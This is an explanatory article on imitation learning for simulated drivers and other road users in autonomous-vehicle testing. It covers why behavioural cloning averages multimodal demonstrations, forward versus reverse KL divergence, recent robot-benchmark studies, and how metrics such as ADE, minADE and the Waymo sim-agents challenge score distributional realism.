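# Imitating the full range of human behaviour: why learned policies average, and what that does to safety testing of autonomous vehicles

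## What does it mean to imitate a whole distribution of behaviour?

Imitation learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of people who already have it, rather than from hand-written rules or a reward for success. Engineers use it to train robots, game characters and self-driving cars. Developers of autonomous vehicles also test them in simulators, against simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians whose behaviour a model has learned from recorded traffic. People in the same situation do different things, some of them careless, so developers learn little from the test unless the simulated road users vary as real ones do.

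A model that imitates a whole distribution of behaviour gives a probability to each thing a driver might do in a situation, and every simulated driver is a new random draw from those probabilities. For example, a camera that records one approach to a junction with a traffic light for a day might show most drivers going straight on, some turning left, a few slowing down and hesitating at a green light before going, and one or two driving through on red. A model of the most common driver would go straight every time, and a model of the best driver would never run the light, so both would leave out things that real drivers do. A model of the average driver would steer somewhere between straight and left, where nobody drove, and some common training objectives lead to this result. Researchers call separate clusters of behaviour, such as turning left and going straight, modes, and data with several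 such clusters multimodal.

### From recordings to a policy

A demonstration is a recording of someone performing the task, stored as a sequence of states and actions. At the junction, the state might contain the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, the lane map and the colour of the light, while the action is the steering and acceleration the driver chose next. A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. Given the scene 20 metres before the stop line, one policy might return "brake gently", and another might return "70% hold speed, 30% slow down for a left turn".

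Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to get a policy from demonstrations. It treats the problem as ordinary supervised learning: the model receives a recorded state, predicts the driver's action, and training reduces the error. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a survey of the field, write the quantity to minimise as

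L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

Here π_θ is the policy with adjustable parameters θ, (sᵢ, aᵢ) are the N recorded state-action pairs, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The penalty is typically squared error for continuous actions, such as a steering angle, and cross-entropy for a choice among discrete actions. Cross-entropy grows as the policy gives less probability to what the driver did.

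Every sᵢ in this formula comes from a recording, so the policy's predictions never affect what it observes next. In a simulator, they may. A rollout is one simulated run from a given starting situation, and it can be open-loop or closed-loop. In open loop, the model observes the first second of the scene and generates the next eight seconds of motion all at once. In closed loop, it observes the scene again at every step, including any changes its last action caused. If a van pulls out after three seconds, the closed-loop model can brake, while the open-loop model continues along its fixed path and through the van.

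In closed loop, the cloned policy is also subject to covariate shift, meaning that its accumulated errors carry it into states that its training data lack. If it drifts slightly wide on the left turn, it reaches a position that few recorded drivers were ever in, so the data contain few examples of how to get back. Its next prediction is therefore worse, and the car drifts further.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic account of how bad this can get. A policy that errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own driving. An eight-second rollout at ten steps a second has T = 80. With one error per thousand steps, a policy whose errors had no consequences would make 0.08 mistakes per rollout on average, whereas the bound is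 6.4. The bound is a worst case, but in some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), which repeatedly lets the learned policy drive, asks the expert for the right action in the states it reached, and adds the answers to the training data. The number of mistakes then grows linearly with T, provided the expert could recover from the policy's mistakes within a few steps. They tried it on steering a car in a racing game, where a human player could supply the corrections. Recorded traffic doesn't allow this, because nobody can go back to the drivers at the junction and ask what they would have done two metres further left.

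Later theory has both raised and lowered the estimate, depending on the assumptions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that error can compound exponentially with task length, even when the policy meets a standard bound on its supervised error. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites recent work on settings where the guarantee does not depend on task length.

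### Why replayed traffic is not enough

A developer could avoid all this by replaying the recorded traffic, but the replay is realistic only as long as the vehicle under test does what the recorded car did. If it brakes earlier or takes another lane, the other cars continue along their recorded paths as if it had not. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) calls this gap between log and simulation "simulation drift", and notes that replayed cars appear far more aggressive than real ones because they never give way.

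Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *AETHER*. They ran four driving systems through the same scenes under two kinds of traffic, for 656 paired episodes. In one, the other cars simply replayed their recorded paths, and in the other, they followed those paths until something blocked them, then braked. Collisions that were not the tested system's fault occurred in 195 episodes under replay and 9 with reactive cars. Of the replay collisions, 98% were rear-end and only 6% came after hard braking by the vehicle under test, so most were recorded cars driving into a vehicle that had merely left its recorded path. Collisions that were the tested system's fault rose from 113 under replay to 139 with reactive cars, a difference too small to separate from chance. The experiment clearly shows that replay produces false collisions, but Li and colleagues say they did not test whether the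 reactive cars drive like people.

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula that sets a simulated car's acceleration from its desired speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Cars that all follow this formula react to traffic, but in much the same way every time. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the IDM cars in an existing planning benchmark with cars controlled by a learned model, and scored the variety of the resulting trajectories. Recorded traffic scored 0.988, the learned cars 0.987 and the IDM cars 0.841.

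Montali and colleagues describe IDM traffic as too accommodating, though that seems to depend on the manoeuvre. In tests by Peng and colleagues, IDM cars collided with the vehicle under test more often than replayed cars did (2.33% against 1.53%). They attribute this to IDM's formula, which considers only the vehicle in front. IDM therefore responds well when that vehicle slows, but badly when a car crosses from the side. Pedestrians and cyclists are harder still to simulate. The original benchmark, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), left them out of its reactive traffic because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model".

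### Realism, coverage and distributional realism

Simulated road users therefore have to be reactive and varied, and "varied" needs a definition. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Igl, Shah and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three properties that are easily confused. A model has realism if everything it generates could have come from the data. Formally, the support of the learned distribution (the set of behaviours it gives any probability) lies inside the support of the data. A model has coverage if it generates every mode in the data at least sometimes. It has distributional realism if it generates each mode as often as that mode occurs in the data, so that the two distributions approximately match.

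In a simplified version of the junction with only two modes, 70% of recorded drivers go straight and 30% turn left. We assume that each simulated manoeuvre looks perfectly natural when watched alone.

| Model | Realism | Coverage | Distributional realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes straight | Yes | No | No |
| 50% straight, 50% left | Yes | Yes | No |
| 70% straight, 30% left | Yes | Yes | Yes |

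Each rollout from the model that always goes straight looks realistic on its own, because most drivers do go straight. The fault shows only across many rollouts, in which no one ever turns left. The 50/50 model does generate left turns, but it produces 500 in a thousand rollouts when real drivers would make 300. A developer who used it to count failures that only left-turning drivers provoke would overstate them by two thirds.

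Coverage does not guarantee realism either. A model that goes straight 69% of the time, turns left 29% of the time and mounts the kerb in the remaining 2% covers both modes and has nearly the right frequencies, but no recorded driver mounted the kerb. An approximate match can also leave out rare behaviour that drivers do show. If one driver in a thousand runs the red light, a model that never does so still matches the recorded frequencies almost perfectly, although that driver may be the one a safety test most needs.

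A model can match the 70/30 split exactly and still be wrong. Suppose the approach has two lanes and everyone in the left one turns left. A model that ignores the lanes and picks each car's direction at random with 70/30 odds gets the junction's totals right but sends some cars straight on from the turning lane. The frequencies have to match in each situation as well as in total, a stricter requirement that Igl and colleagues leave to future work. Terms also vary across the field. Montali and colleagues use "realistic" on its own to mean matching the full distribution of human behaviour, which Igl and colleagues call distributional realism.

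### Whose frequencies?

Much of the research on simulated road users uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD), which the autonomous-driving company Waymo released in 2021. It has about 487,000 training scenes of nine seconds each, with a map and the tracks of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at ten steps a second. The scenes are overlapping cuts from 103,354 longer segments, which total 574 hours of traffic in six US cities. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021, *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*) selected these segments by searching a much larger archive for merges, unprotected turns, close encounters and other interactions.

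That selection matters for distributional realism. Ettinger and colleagues observe that vehicles in ordinary traffic mostly drive straight at a constant speed, and a dataset of interesting moments contains less of that than the road does. A model that matched WOMD perfectly would therefore reproduce the frequencies of WOMD rather than those of ordinary traffic. Some of the drivers in WOMD are also not human, since Waymo describes its open data as an unlabelled mixture of manual and autonomous driving.

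Other features of the data have the opposite effect, making the recorded driving blander. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared WOMD with helicopter footage of driverless taxis in Phoenix and found that it underrepresents short headways and abrupt braking. One likely cause is the software that produced the tracks, which uses later frames to smooth earlier ones and so understates sudden movements. But the footage dates from 2023 and the WOMD recordings from before 2021, and Zhang and colleagues accept that changes in the taxis' own software could explain part of the gap.

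### Why drivers in the same state act differently

Some of the variation at the junction comes from differences between people, such as where they are going and how patient they are. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 63 drivers in repeated runs on a simulated motorway and found that stable differences between drivers accounted for 52–61% of the variance in the main driving measures.

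The same person also drives differently from one occasion to the next, and may stop at an amber light on Tuesday but drive through it on Wednesday. In the experiment in *On the calibration of stochastic car following models* (2023), one driver followed an autonomous car that repeated the same programmed trajectory nine times. The driver's response still changed from run to run, more in the distance kept than in the speed. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked at shorter stretches of driving. For the time gap that a driver wants to keep when following closely, only 16% of the variance lay between drivers, while 29% lay between different drives by the same person and 55% between episodes within one drive. Part of that last share is estimation error, because some episodes lasted only 15 seconds. Other ways of fitting the model put the share between drivers at 9% to 37%.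 The contrast with the 52–61% is also partly arithmetic, since a measure taken over a whole drive averages out the moment-to-moment changes. These studies measure spread, and a wide spread of following distances need not fall into separate modes.

Behaviour can also appear to vary because the driver knew something the model does not. If the recorded state omits the colour of a traffic light, some cars will stop and others will go in situations that look identical in the data, even though no driver was undecided. Zhang and colleagues report that 71.7% of the traffic-signal states in the raw WOMD data are unknown or missing. A pedestrian visible to the driver but not to the recording vehicle would have the same effect.

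A simulator should treat these causes differently. An impatient driver should stay impatient for the whole rollout, while a hesitation should pass quickly. A red light is red for every car on the approach, so the simulator cannot sample its colour separately for each car. But behavioural cloning receives only pairs of states and actions, in which a difference in character, a brief hesitation and an unrecorded traffic light all appear as one observed state followed by several different actions.

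## Why does a policy trained on varied demonstrations learn the average?

When recorded drivers do different things in the same state, no single prediction can match them all. Behavioural cloning trains the policy to make the prediction with the lowest average penalty. For continuous actions such as steering, the penalty is usually squared error, which is lowest at the mean of the recorded actions, even if no driver did anything close to the mean.

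### Squared error is lowest at the mean

Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road. Half the recorded drivers steer left around it (−1), the other half steer right (+1), and a steering value of 0 leads straight into it. A policy that predicts the value c has an average squared error of

½(c + 1)² + ½(c − 1)² = c² + 1

Predicting −1 is right for half the drivers and wrong by 2 for the rest, so its mean squared error is ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. Predicting +1 gives the same error. Predicting 0, which leads to a crash, is wrong by 1 for every driver, so its mean squared error is 1, the lowest of any prediction.

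The same holds for any set of actions. Write f(s) for the policy's prediction in state s, and m(s) for the mean of the actions a that drivers took there. The error f(s) − a is the sum of f(s) − m(s) and m(s) − a. Squaring that sum and averaging over the drivers gives

E[(f(s) − a)² | s] = (f(s) − m(s))² + Var(a | s)

The cross term drops out because the average deviation from a mean is zero. Training can change only the first term on the right, which reaches zero when f(s) = m(s). The second term is the variance of the drivers' actions, which no prediction can reduce. In the obstacle example, m is 0 and the variance is 1, which gives the c² + 1 above. Bishop (1994) derived this result for neural networks in *Mixture Density Networks* and pointed out that the average of several correct answers need not be correct.

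The policy also averages when the split is uneven. At the junction where 70% of drivers go straight on (coded as 0) and 30% turn left (coded as 1), the mean is 0.3. Predicting the mean gives a mean squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for always going straight and 0.70 for always turning left. The policy therefore steers about a third of the way into the turn, along a path that no driver took.

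Neither more data nor a larger network prevents averaging. Bishop's derivation of the mean assumes infinite data and a network flexible enough to represent any function. With ten recordings at the obstacle, six to the left and four to the right, the best prediction is −0.2. With a million recordings, it is almost exactly 0. A larger network can follow m(s) more closely as the state changes, but at the obstacle m(s) is still 0. Extra information about the state would help. If the recordings included each driver's destination, and that determined the side they chose, there would be two states with one mode each.

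Bishop demonstrated the problem with 1,000 points from a wavy curve, x = t + 0.3 sin(2πt), plus a little noise. A network with five hidden units learned to predict x from t very well. Bishop then trained a network to predict t from x. For values of x near the middle of the range, three values of t are correct, and the network fitted the points badly, even with 20 hidden units and careful tuning. Bishop's other example was a robot arm with two links, which can reach some points with its elbow either up or down. Averaging the two sets of joint angles gives a straight arm that points at the target but reaches past it.

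Absolute error is lowest at the median rather than the mean. At the obstacle, every prediction from −1 to +1 has the same mean absolute error of 1, so training does not steer the policy away from the middle. At the 70/30 junction, the median action is to go straight, so a policy trained on absolute error avoids half-turns but also never turns left.

Averaging is harmless when actions are discrete and the policy is trained with cross-entropy. If the policy chooses among "left", "straight" and "right", each recorded action is a label such as (1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1). Bishop's result still applies, so the network's output approaches the average label, (½, 0, ½), which correctly gives the probability of each action. Averaging does harm when the policy carries out the average as an action. Multimodal models, including the mixture of Gaussians that Bishop proposed, avoid this by predicting a distribution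 that can have more than one peak.

### A single Gaussian still aims at the obstacle

Simply making the policy random is not enough. A common choice for continuous actions is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit one, picks the μ and σ that make the recorded actions most probable. At the obstacle, this amounts to minimising

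log σ + (μ² + 1) / (2σ²)

The expression is lowest at μ = 0 for any σ. At μ = 0, its slope in σ is 1/σ − 1/σ³, which is zero at σ = 1. The best Gaussian therefore has its mean on the obstacle and a standard deviation of 1. Bishop showed more generally that if σ is the same in every state, maximum likelihood and least squares give the same mean, and the best σ² is the remaining mean squared error.

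This policy's most probable steering value is still 0, and if any value within 0.5 of 0 hits the obstacle, about 38% of its samples cause a crash. Another 48% are within 0.5 of a value a driver chose, and the remaining 13% are sharper turns than that.

The Gaussian records only the mean and variance of the data. Drivers who wander smoothly around the centre of an empty road would produce the same fit as drivers who split around an obstacle, if both groups had the same mean and variance.

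A simulator that draws a new action at every step can make the averaging worse, because draws to the left and right cancel out, whereas a real driver who has started to go left keeps going left. Suppose the state changes little over one second, and the policy draws ten independent steering values in that time. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.32 and falls within 0.5 of zero 89% of the time.

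### Two directions of Kullback-Leibler divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Write p(a) for the probability of an action in the data and q(a) for its probability under the policy, both in the same state. Then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q gives a different quantity. Researchers call KL(p ‖ q) the forward divergence and KL(q ‖ p) the reverse.

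Splitting the logarithm shows where behavioural cloning belongs:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log p(a) − Σ p(a) log q(a)

The first sum depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The second sum is the average log-probability that the policy gives to the recorded actions. Minimising the forward divergence therefore means maximising this second sum, which is maximum likelihood again. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses this connection to describe several imitation methods as minimising different divergences between the learner and the expert.

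The forward divergence weights each action by how often drivers took it. If drivers sometimes steer left and the policy gives that no probability, p/q is infinite, and so is the divergence. An action that no driver took has a weight of zero, so giving it probability increases the divergence only indirectly, by leaving less probability for the actions drivers did take. The reverse divergence weights each action by how often the policy takes it. It becomes very large if the policy does something that drivers almost never do, but increases only a little if the policy leaves out a whole mode.

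Suppose the drivers at the obstacle vary around −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each side. We can compare two Gaussian policies, a wide one that spans both modes and a narrow one that matches only the right-hand mode.

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide: mean 0, standard deviation 1.02 | 0.94 | 3.7 |
| Narrow: mean +1, standard deviation 0.2 | 24.3 | 0.69 |

The narrow policy has a huge forward divergence because half the drivers went left, where it gives almost no probability. Its reverse divergence is just log 2, or 0.69, because it only does things that drivers also do, though twice as often. The wide policy has a lower forward divergence, even though it often hits the obstacle. Those collisions give it a higher reverse divergence. With a single Gaussian, then, the forward divergence is mean-seeking and the reverse is mode-seeking.

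Papers often call the forward divergence mode-covering, as *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) does. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) calls it mode averaging and warns that the resulting behaviour can be dangerous. The two descriptions are compatible, because a single Gaussian can cover both modes only by also covering the gap between them. A policy with two peaks could match the drivers exactly, and both divergences would then be zero. Averaging therefore comes from combining the forward divergence with a model that has only one peak.

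Ke and colleagues argue that in many tasks it is enough to imitate one mode. A robot that always passes a tree on the left reproduces only half of what it saw, but the expert has already shown that route to be safe. They tested this on a small problem with three actions, where the expert chooses the first two equally often and never the third. The learner can always take the first action, always take the second, or use a mixture that sometimes takes the third. Even if that mixture took the third action 80% of the time, its forward divergence would be log 5, or about 1.6, while the forward divergence of a policy that always took the first action would be infinite. When Ke and colleagues computed the divergences exactly, minimising the forward divergence gave the mixture, and minimising the reverse divergence gave a single expert action. They found the same pattern in a small grid world with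 an undesirable cell between two good routes.

Researchers disagree about whether generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) averages different behaviours. GAIL trains a policy against a classifier that separates the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and it minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is symmetric. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* describes GAIL as more mode-seeking than behavioural cloning. Ke and colleagues found that it interpolated between the modes in their small problems, though they say the outcome depends on the task, the demonstrations and where the optimisation starts.

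Reverse KL is also hard to use with recordings. It requires the probability that a driver would have taken each action the policy tries, including actions that appear nowhere in the data. Ke and colleagues estimate this with a classifier or by asking the expert, and they acknowledge that a finite sample cannot show exactly where the expert's behaviour ends. Their larger experiments on simulated robots used demonstrations with only one mode, so their evidence that reverse KL handles several modes comes from the two small problems. In the larger experiments, they also had to mix in some of the task's true reward to make training reliable.

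Neither result is good enough for a simulated road user, because averaging makes its behaviour less realistic and keeping only one mode reduces its coverage of human behaviour. "Mode collapse" can refer to either result.

### Averaging in trained policies

In *ABC*, Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues (2022) ran an early test with a point moving on a plane. The point started in the bottom left corner and was rewarded for reaching either the top left or the bottom right. Touching a forbidden square in the middle ended the episode. They recorded 1,000 trajectories to each target and trained a Gaussian policy by behavioural cloning on each set, then on both sets together. Their method, adversarial behavioural cloning (ABC), replaces the usual loss with a learned classifier, which makes it mode-seeking.

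| Training data | Behavioural cloning | ABC |
|---|---|---|
| Top left only | 758 | 778 |
| Bottom right only | 779 | 751 |
| Both | 0.22 | 758 |

Behavioural cloning went from near-expert reward to almost none when trained on the combined set, although that set had twice as many good demonstrations. ABC kept its reward, but a policy can do that by always choosing one target, so the reward doesn't measure coverage.

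Hudson and colleagues also found that the mean can be a poor guide even when the data have only one mode. They took 200 trajectories from a skilled simulated hopping robot and added 100 from a robot acting at random. The random actions moved the mean but did not change the most common action. Behavioural cloning's reward fell from 631 to 10, and ABC's fell from 622 to 527. Since then, many robotics researchers have turned to generative policies, which learn a distribution over actions and sample from it. Flow models, a widely used kind, start from random noise and turn it into an action over several small steps.

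Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, built four navigation tasks with a known number of modes. One has two routes around obstacles, another has four routes, from two left-or-right decisions in a row, and the other two have 16 routes each. Each task has 1,000 demonstrations. The policy receives one picture of the scene and outputs the whole 60-step path at once. A path succeeds if it avoids the obstacles, ends close to a valid endpoint and is at least 80% as long as the average demonstrated path.

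The deterministic policy, which always returns the same path for the same picture, predicted a path between the valid routes and never succeeded on any of the four tasks. Seven generative policies were trained on the same data, and the best of them succeeded in 100% of runs on the two-route task and 96% on the four-route task. On the 16-route tasks, the best succeeded in only 52% of runs, even though most of these policies found nearly every route. Many of the paths they produced between the valid routes still hit something.

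The derivation above uses squared error, but the deterministic policy in this experiment appears to have used absolute error, so its target was the median. When the modes are split evenly on both sides, the median can also lie in the middle, and the policy failed as the obstacle example predicts.

### How often does one state have several modes?

All these examples have several modes by design. Averaging seems to matter much less in ordinary robot benchmarks, and two recent studies suggest that their data seldom contain separate modes.

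Datres and colleagues estimated the number of modes directly. For a given state, they looked for similar states in other demonstrations and collected the actions that followed. They fitted a smooth distribution to these states and actions and counted its peaks for the given state, ignoring any with less than 2.5% of the probability. On the four navigation tasks, the method gave 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92 modes, almost exactly the true numbers. The table shows the results for robot data, counting modes in the next 10 or the next 30 actions. It also gives the scores of the deterministic policy (regression) and of the best generative policy at the end of training.

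| Task | Estimated modes (10 / 30 actions) | Regression | Best generative policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (following spoken-style instructions) | 1.01 / 1.03 | 93.6% | 97.1% |
| Meta-World (50 robot-arm tasks) | 1.04 / 1.07 | 57.7% | 73.5% |
| Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block) | 1.07 / 1.01 | 0.72 of 1 | 0.83 of 1 |
| BlockPush (moving two blocks) | 1.14 / 1.16 | 1.99 of 2 | 1.92 of 2 |
| Kitchen (a sequence of kitchen tasks) | 1.14 / 1.23 | 2.76 of 4 | 3.21 of 4 |
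| Tissue grasping (a surgical robot) | 1.47 / 2.27 | 0% | 95% |

In the first five tasks, the estimates barely exceed one. Datres and colleagues call regression competitive there, which is fair on average, but the results differ widely between tasks. Regression came first on BlockPush and lost by 16 percentage points on Meta-World. When the Kitchen policies worked from camera images, regression completed an average of 0.53 of four tasks and the best generative policy 2.33. The comparison also favours generative policies, because it sets one regression policy against the best of several generative ones, which included a flow model that scored only 34% on Meta-World.

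Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in a different way in *Much Ado About Noising*. They compared regression with flow models on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architecture for both, which they say earlier comparisons had not done. The flow models were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mainly those that need high precision, such as inserting one part into another.

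They then replaced each flow model's random action with the average of 64 samples. If the samples had fallen into separate modes, the average should have landed between them and failed. Success dropped only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T, from 0.99 to 0.97 on Kitchen and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang, a precise assembly task. They also sampled actions in states they chose for their ambiguity, such as one where the robot could approach a T-shaped block equally well from either side, and the samples formed a single cluster. But both tests examine the trained policy, and a policy that had dropped a mode would also pass them. In the Push-T example, every sample went to the same side.

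In a further experiment, Pan and colleagues removed the variety from the data by collecting new demonstrations from a policy that always acts the same way in the same state. The flow model still beat regression, by 0.72 to 0.64, so it must have some advantage besides handling multiple modes. But the gap was only 8 points, down from 20 on the original human data, where the scores were 0.78 and 0.58. Pan and colleagues allow that some hidden multimodality may remain. The new demonstrations may also have been easier to learn for other reasons.

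Pan and colleagues credit most of the flow model's advantage to two features. The model refines an action over several steps, each with its own training target, and it trains on actions with noise added. To test this, they built a policy with only those two features. Its first step guesses an action, and its second improves the guess, having learned to recover demonstrated actions from noisy versions. Both steps are trained to minimise squared error, and the policy uses no randomness when it runs. It matched the flow models in almost every test, whereas policies with only one of the two features did no better than regression. They think the second step pulls a poor guess back towards plausible actions when the robot is in an unfamiliar state.

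The two findings fit the mathematics. Minimising squared error averages the actions taken in the same state, but in a small dataset with detailed observations, hardly any two demonstrations share a state. A person who goes left and one who goes right will have started from slightly different positions, so a flexible network can learn to switch sides as the position changes. Pan and colleagues show that regression still predicts the middle when the two actions occur in exactly the same state. So regression may succeed on a few hundred demonstrations partly because the data are sparse, and collecting more could bring the averaging back.

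### When one good action is not enough

Pan and colleagues say that a robot needs only one action that works, whereas a generative model of text or images should produce varied samples. A simulated road user should also produce varied behaviour. Most scores in both studies measure whether the robot completed its task, so a policy that had lost half the demonstrated behaviour could still get a perfect score.

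Pan and colleagues did check variety on Kitchen, where people complete the tasks in different orders. Over 1,000 runs, regression produced about as many different orders as the flow model. A deterministic policy can vary the order because small differences between runs lead it to different choices. But if a developer restarts a simulator from the same recorded scene and nothing in the simulation is random, a deterministic driver does the same thing every time.

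The tissue-grasping task shows all the possible outcomes on a physical robot. Datres and colleagues had a surgical robot grasp a piece of artificial bowel on either side of a sensitive area that it must not touch. They recorded 45 demonstrations on each side. The policy observes only the position of the instrument and whether the gripper is open, so the two kinds of demonstration begin in the same state.

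- Regression grasped the forbidden area between the two sides in all 20 trials.
- A flow model succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and used both sides about equally.
- A policy with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that selects which behaviour to carry out, succeeded in 17 of 20 trials but used only one side.
- Another latent-variable policy also succeeded in 17 trials, and used both.

The last two have the same success rate, and only counting the sides shows that one has lost a mode. Datres and colleagues designed this small task to have two modes, so it shows what averaging can do but not how common the problem is.

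### From robot benchmarks to traffic

Both studies used robot tasks, so their mode counts are weak evidence of how often drivers in the same state split into separate groups. The average over all driving states would probably be low too, since an open road often allows only one sensible action. But an average of 1.14 modes, as in Kitchen, could mean that 14% of states have two modes and the rest have one. Datres and colleagues likewise point out that ambiguity in robot tasks may lie mostly at the start of a task or at a branch. On the road, the branches are junctions, merges and crossings, where safety tests are most informative.

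The count also depends on how far ahead one looks. Thirty metres before a junction, a driver who will turn left and a driver who will go straight may do nearly the same thing for the next tenth of a second, but their paths separate completely over the next eight seconds. For a similar reason, the tissue-grasping estimate rose from 1.47 to 2.27 when the window grew from 10 actions to 30. A low count for single actions would therefore not prove that whole manoeuvres have only one mode.

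WOMD's bias towards interactions should raise its share of branching states. The missing traffic-light colours add modes even where the light determined what each driver did. A policy that averages the drivers who stopped at red with those who went on green would roll slowly through the junction.

When drivers differ only in degree, as they may in following distance, some real drivers behave like the average. A regression policy would then look realistic at every moment, but it would still leave out the drivers who follow too closely.

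## How can one tell whether simulated behaviour matches the real distribution?

Watching a few rollouts may not reveal averaged or missing behaviour, so developers need a score that compares simulated behaviour with real behaviour. But a recording shows only one future for each scene. At the 70/30 junction, each recorded driver either went straight or turned left, and the probabilities appear only across many recordings.

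### Distance from the recorded path

Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between a simulated road user's position and the recorded one:

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖

Here x̂ₜ is the simulated position at step t, xₜ is the recorded position and T is the number of steps. When there are several rollouts, researchers average the ADE over them.

Suppose the two paths at the junction are 10 metres apart on average, and the simulator reproduces each path perfectly. A rollout has an error of 0 if it makes the recorded driver's choice and 10 metres if it doesn't. A simulator that always goes straight is wrong for 30% of drivers, so its ADE is 3 metres. A simulator with the correct 70/30 split makes a different choice from the recorded driver 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so its ADE is 4.2 metres. The second simulator has a worse ADE because it varies its choices as real drivers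 do.

Minimum ADE (minADE) counts only the rollout closest to the recording. In 32 rollouts, the 70/30 simulator almost always produces both manoeuvres, so its minADE is practically zero, but so is that of a 50/50 simulator. Even a simulator that turns left only 3% of the time produces at least one left turn in 62% of sets of 32 rollouts. Its minADE is about 1.1 metres, against 3 metres for one that never turns. The score therefore depends mainly on whether a simulator produces each manoeuvre at all, and little on how often. The other 31 rollouts could all end on the pavement without affecting it.

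ADE and minADE can rank simulators in opposite orders. Montali and colleagues tested a motion-prediction model, Wayformer, that repeated its most likely prediction 32 times. Its ADE was 2.50 metres, better than the 3.86 metres of MVTE, the 2023 challenge winner, which varied its rollouts. But MVTE had the lower minADE, at 1.67 metres compared with Wayformer's 2.50.

### Frequencies of a single feature

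Another approach is to compare histograms. A researcher picks a feature, such as the distance each car travels or the curvature of its path, and collects its values from real and simulated traffic. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two histograms, p and q, are:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the two histograms match and log 2, or about 0.69, when they do not overlap. It is never infinite, because m, the average of the two histograms, is above zero wherever either histogram is. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance. An earlier simulator, Symphony, used such a score on path curvature.

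At the junction, curvature separates left turns from straight driving. The divergence is 0 for the 70/30 simulator, 0.021 for the 50/50 simulator and 0.117 for one that always goes straight. Unlike minADE, this score depends on how often each behaviour occurs.

Comparing the simulated and real distributions of a feature such as curvature tests only that feature, and usually over a whole dataset at once. A simulator that ignores whether a car is in a turning lane would therefore get a perfect curvature score if its overall distribution of curvature matched the real one. Montali and colleagues found that dataset-wide comparisons were not very sensitive.

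A simulator can also match real traffic closely on one feature and have serious faults in others. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared several simulators with recorded traffic. CAT-K, a simulator fine-tuned on its own rollouts, had the closest match on distance to the nearest road user, with a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.0053. Yet moving road users collided in 15.7% of its scenes, compared with 5.2% of the recorded ones.

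### How the Waymo benchmark works

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) is a public benchmark built on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and most recent work on simulated road users reports its score. The benchmark compares each simulated scene with its own recording on several features and combines the results into one score.

1. The entrant receives a map and one second of recorded motion. Waymo keeps the next eight seconds of the test scenes secret.
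2. The entrant's simulator generates 32 rollouts of eight seconds, moving every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian present at the start, up to 128 in all. It must observe the updated scene every tenth of a second. The model that drives the autonomous vehicle must be separate from the one that moves everyone else, so that a developer could replace it.
3. The evaluation software computes features for each road user. Four describe motion: speed, acceleration, turning rate and the change in turning rate. The others include the distance to the nearest object, the time to collision, the distance to the road edge, and whether the road user collided or left the road.
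4. For each road user and feature, the software builds a histogram of the simulated values. It ignores when each value occurred, so 32 rollouts of 80 steps contribute 2,560 speeds to one histogram. Collisions and road departures count once per rollout, as yes or no.
5. The software looks up the recorded values in these histograms. If the recorded car did not collide and 2 of the 32 simulated ones did, the likelihood of the recording on that feature is about 30/32, or 0.94.
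6. A weighted average over features and scenes gives the final score, called the realism meta-metric.

Montali and colleagues left out timing so that a simulator would not have to brake at exactly the moment the recorded driver did. As a result, even a perfect copy of the recording does not score 1. A car's speed changes over eight seconds, so the histogram spreads over many values and gives each only a modest probability. When they submitted 32 copies of each recording, speed scored 0.561 and the whole metric 0.722 under the 2023 rules.

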